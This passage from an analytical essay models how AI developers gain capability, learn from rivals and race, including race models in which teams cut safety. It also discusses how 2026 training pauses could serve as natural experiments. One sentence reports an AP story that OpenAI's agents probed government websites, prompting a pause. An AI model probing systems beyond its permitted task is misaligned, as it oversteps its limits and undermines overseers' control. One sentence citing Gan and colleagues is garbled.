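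A decomposition of the frontier must start with the developer that leads at the end. B gained 19 points, but the first 5 only brought it level with A's old score, so the frontier rose by 19 − 5 = 14. The many-developer model can then divide B's 19 points by source. Suppose 8 came from B's own research, 7 from a common trend that helped everyone equally, and 4 from learning. Without the common trend, A and B would both have scored 7 points less, and the frontier would have been 7 points lower. Without B's learning, it would have been 4 points lower. Without B's own research, B would have scored 156 and A would have led with 158, so the frontier would have been only 6 points lower.

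The three losses add up to 17 points, more than the frontier rose, so an analyst can't read them as shares of its progress. In a real calculation, the analyst would also need to rerun the whole model for each case instead of just subtracting, because if B had done less research of its own, it would have been further behind A and might have learned more.

### Estimating capability between releases

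The equations for C_i and y_i form a *state-space model*, a standard way to track a quantity that changes constantly but is measured only occasionally and with error. The first equation predicts the hidden quantity, and the second relates it to the measurement.

Suppose the model predicts that a company has reached 155, with a standard error of 3 points. The company then releases an AI model that scores 159, with a standard error of 2. The best estimate weights each number by its precision, 9/13 for the score and 4/13 for the prediction, which yields about 157.8 with a standard error of 1.7. Uncertainty then grows again until the next release, so a company that releases nothing for six months gets a wide range rather than a flat line.

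Most companies have too few releases for reliable estimates of their own pace. A *hierarchical model* treats the companies as members of one population, so each company's estimate also draws on data from the others. Suppose companies gain 14 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A newcomer's two releases suggest 20 points a year, but with a standard error of 6. The model gives the newcomer's own data a weight of one fifth and estimates 15.2. If more releases still suggested 20 but cut the standard error to 1.5, the weight would be four fifths and the estimate 18.8.

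This borrowing makes the estimates more stable, but it could hide what Yudkowsky predicted, because a company that had begun to pull away would at first look like an average company with lucky results. The analyst can reduce the problem by assuming a population in which extreme companies are more common, and should check whether that changes the answer.

### Effort that depends on the gap

So far each company's research share x_i has been fixed, but companies choose it, and their choice may depend on how far ahead or behind they are. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to heavily cited ones, and competition by how small profit margins were. Patents rose with competition and then fell, with the fitted curve peaking at margins of about 5%. An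 industry with 10% margins would have about 36% fewer patents than at the peak, and one with no margin about 44% fewer.

Competition could have been a result of innovation rather than a cause. The study therefore used privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority, which changed competition for reasons that had little to do with innovation, and the curve barely changed. The curve had the same shape when research spending replaced patents, but the result was not statistically significant because the sample was smaller.

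In their explanation, two firms that are level earn little when they compete hard, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is already behind earns little anyway, and fierce competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up. Level firms feel little pressure to innovate when competition is weak and tend to stay level, but when it is strong, one soon gets ahead and the other may stop trying to catch up. The theory predicts that the average gap between leaders and followers grows with competition, as it does in the British data. Strong competition in AI could therefore produce a wide gap between developers.

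The result may not transfer well to AI. AI developers pay for much of their research with investors' money, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a company that is behind and losing money can still increase its effort. Profit margins are also a poor measure of competition among companies that lose money on purpose.

A company that speeds up its own research because it is behind can look like one that benefits from diffusion. Suppose a follower learns nothing from others but raises its research speed by 0.1 points a month for each point it is behind. Its scores will match those of a follower that does research at a constant speed and closes a tenth of the gap each month by learning from others. Even if the leader stopped improving, the scores wouldn't distinguish the two, because both followers would slow down as the gap closed. The difference would appear only in records of how much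 compute and staff each follower put into research.

Companies can also gain speed by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each with a reason to skimp on precautions. In this model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about each other.

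A two-team example shows how information can increase the chance of disaster. Each team has a random skill between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the higher skill minus safety wins, and a winner with safety s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, both choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both skills, the better team chooses a safety equal to its lead, because with any more it could lose. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%.

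The danger is lower if losing is less bad. If the losing team would still get half of what the winner gets, teams that know nothing choose full safety, while full information leads to disaster 42% of the time. According to Gan, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used a 2024 model to study how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race together affect risk, working out safety choices under different information about countries' capabilities.

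Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether countries are in such a race. They argue that the case for racing underestimates its danger, and that a country can influence whether its rival races. They present that case as a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. If their objections are right, effort depends partly on what each side expects of the other.

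In Gan's model, developers may still race each other even when monitoring is good enough to support a pause. This makes effort hard to predict even with perfect data on technology. The many-developer model should therefore use records of what companies did to estimate how their research shares respond to the gap, rather than derive the response from assumed payoffs.

### Tests on simulated and held-out data

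Before fitting the model to real companies, an analyst should test whether it can recover known values from simulated data. The analyst chooses values for diffusion, feedback and the common trend, simulates ten companies for several years, and keeps only the scores and release dates, which are what an outsider would see. The analyst then fits the model to these data and repeats the process several hundred times. The model's 90% intervals should contain each chosen value about 90% of the time and be narrow enough to be useful.

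A rough calculation suggests that diffusion would fail this test with today's public data. If the leader jumps 4 points above its trend, a follower that closes a tenth of the extra gap each month still has 2.2 points of it left after six months, and a follower that closes a thirtieth has 3.3. If each measurement of the extra gap has a standard error of 2 points, an analyst would need about 14 such jumps to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. In the ECI record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, only two releases, o1-mini and o1, raised the frontier by 4 points or more.

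The simulations should also include worlds that break the model's assumptions. For example, the analyst could simulate followers that can absorb only a limited amount each month, then fit the model with no such limit. If the fitted model predicts a stable gap when the simulated leader keeps pulling further ahead, the same prediction about real companies is not evidence that their gap is stable.

The analyst could separately test the model's predictions by leaving out all of one company's scores, fitting the model to the others, and then predicting the scores of that company's releases from its compute and the field's progress. An easier test would also give the model the company's past scores and predict only the next one. Both tests should use only information available at the time, including the edition of the index in use then, because Epoch AI revises past scores.

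The model's predictions have to beat a simple rule, such as adding 14 points a year to a company's last score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025, so the rule predicts about 157 for a successor three months later. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1, less than 2 points below the prediction. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the score, so it would take many releases to show that a complicated model does better. Even good predictions wouldn't settle how much companies learn from each other, because of the reflection problem.

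### Shocks to one company and the pauses of 2026

A sudden shock to one company can help distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary data equally well. *Inferential Theory for Granular Instrumental Variables in High Dimensions* (2022) describes a method by Gabaix and Koijen that uses shocks to individual firms as *instruments*. An instrument changes a suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. The laboratory fire in the earlier network example would be an instrument. The method needs a concentrated market, in which a shock to one firm is large enough to affect everyone, and AI meets that condition.

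It is harder to guarantee that an event at one company affects its rivals only through what they learn. A company that loses a data centre may rent chips that its rivals wanted, which slows them down even if they learn just as much. A company that stops training may free up chips for its rivals and speed them up.

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 was far too short for such a test. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for those two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At 14 points a year, even a complete halt for two weeks would have set OpenAI back only about half a point. A setback of 4 points, twice the standard error assumed above, would take a halt of about three and a half months.

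The effect on followers would be smaller still. Two of the followers described earlier are each 7.5 points behind, but one relies mostly on diffusion and the other only on its own research. If the leader stopped for half a month, the first would close 0.61 points of the gap and the second 0.63. Even after six months, they would have closed 5.6 and 7.5 points, a difference about as large as the error in a single measurement.

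Other companies were also slowing down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A follower that learned from both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had less to learn from both at the same time. An analyst also couldn't use Anthropic's progress to estimate how OpenAI would have progressed without a pause.

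The pauses did not happen at random either. OpenAI tightened its controls because its models had become capable enough to be dangerous, so its pause may have come just after unusually fast progress. If progress then returned to its normal speed, the slowdown would look like an effect of the pause. The pause was also partial, since OpenAI's researchers could continue other work and competitors could still use its released models.

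A broader pause in September could be more useful. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with software tools. If research teams lost their best AI assistants, OpenAI could compare how quickly they completed similar experiments before and after the pause began. Teams that weren't training the paused models would be the most informative, because the halt in training wouldn't directly affect their work. This comparison would help measure feedback inside OpenAI, but it would reveal little about what other companies learn from OpenAI.

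### What companies would have to disclose

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and feasibly publish. The data would be used to measure feedback in a model without separate actors, so a model with many developers would need the same figures for each company and date, plus records of learning and releases that aren't on the list.

| Part of the model | Data needed | What outsiders have now |
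|---|---|---|
| Research compute (x_i K_i) | Compute for experiments and for AI used in research, by field and date | An estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and almost nothing on AI used in research |
| Efficiency (a_i) | Research staff by role and seniority, and total R&D spending | Mostly total headcounts and some spending estimates |
| Common trend (τ and b_i) | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several sizes | Uncertain estimates |
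| Feedback (ρ) | Trials of how much better AI speeds up research | Mostly staff surveys |
| Learning (δ_i and w_ij) | Dates when companies adopted methods, hired rivals' staff or lost access to rivals' models (not on the list) | Scattered reports |
| Release rule (ℓ_i and k_i) | Scores and completion dates of internal models (not on the list) | A few announcements |

Spending is a difficult measure of research effort because wages and the price of compute move in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the growth of research effort as a geometric average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on staff, 50% on experiments and 20% on running AI researchers. If these inputs grow 2-fold, 3-fold and 10-fold in a year, research effort grows by 2^0.3 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.2, or about 3.4-fold.

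To find out whether staff can replace compute, a company could give teams random amounts of each. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make these trade-offs at work.

If the race models are right, publishing everything could lead companies to cut back on safety, because they would know exactly how close their rivals are. Independent evaluators could instead collect the internal scores in confidence and publish only the estimated rates of diffusion and feedback. They would need to run the same tests at each company every month. If their measurements of the gap were accurate to half a point instead of 2 points, a single 4-point jump could be enough to distinguish the two rates of diffusion,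 which now takes about 14 such jumps.
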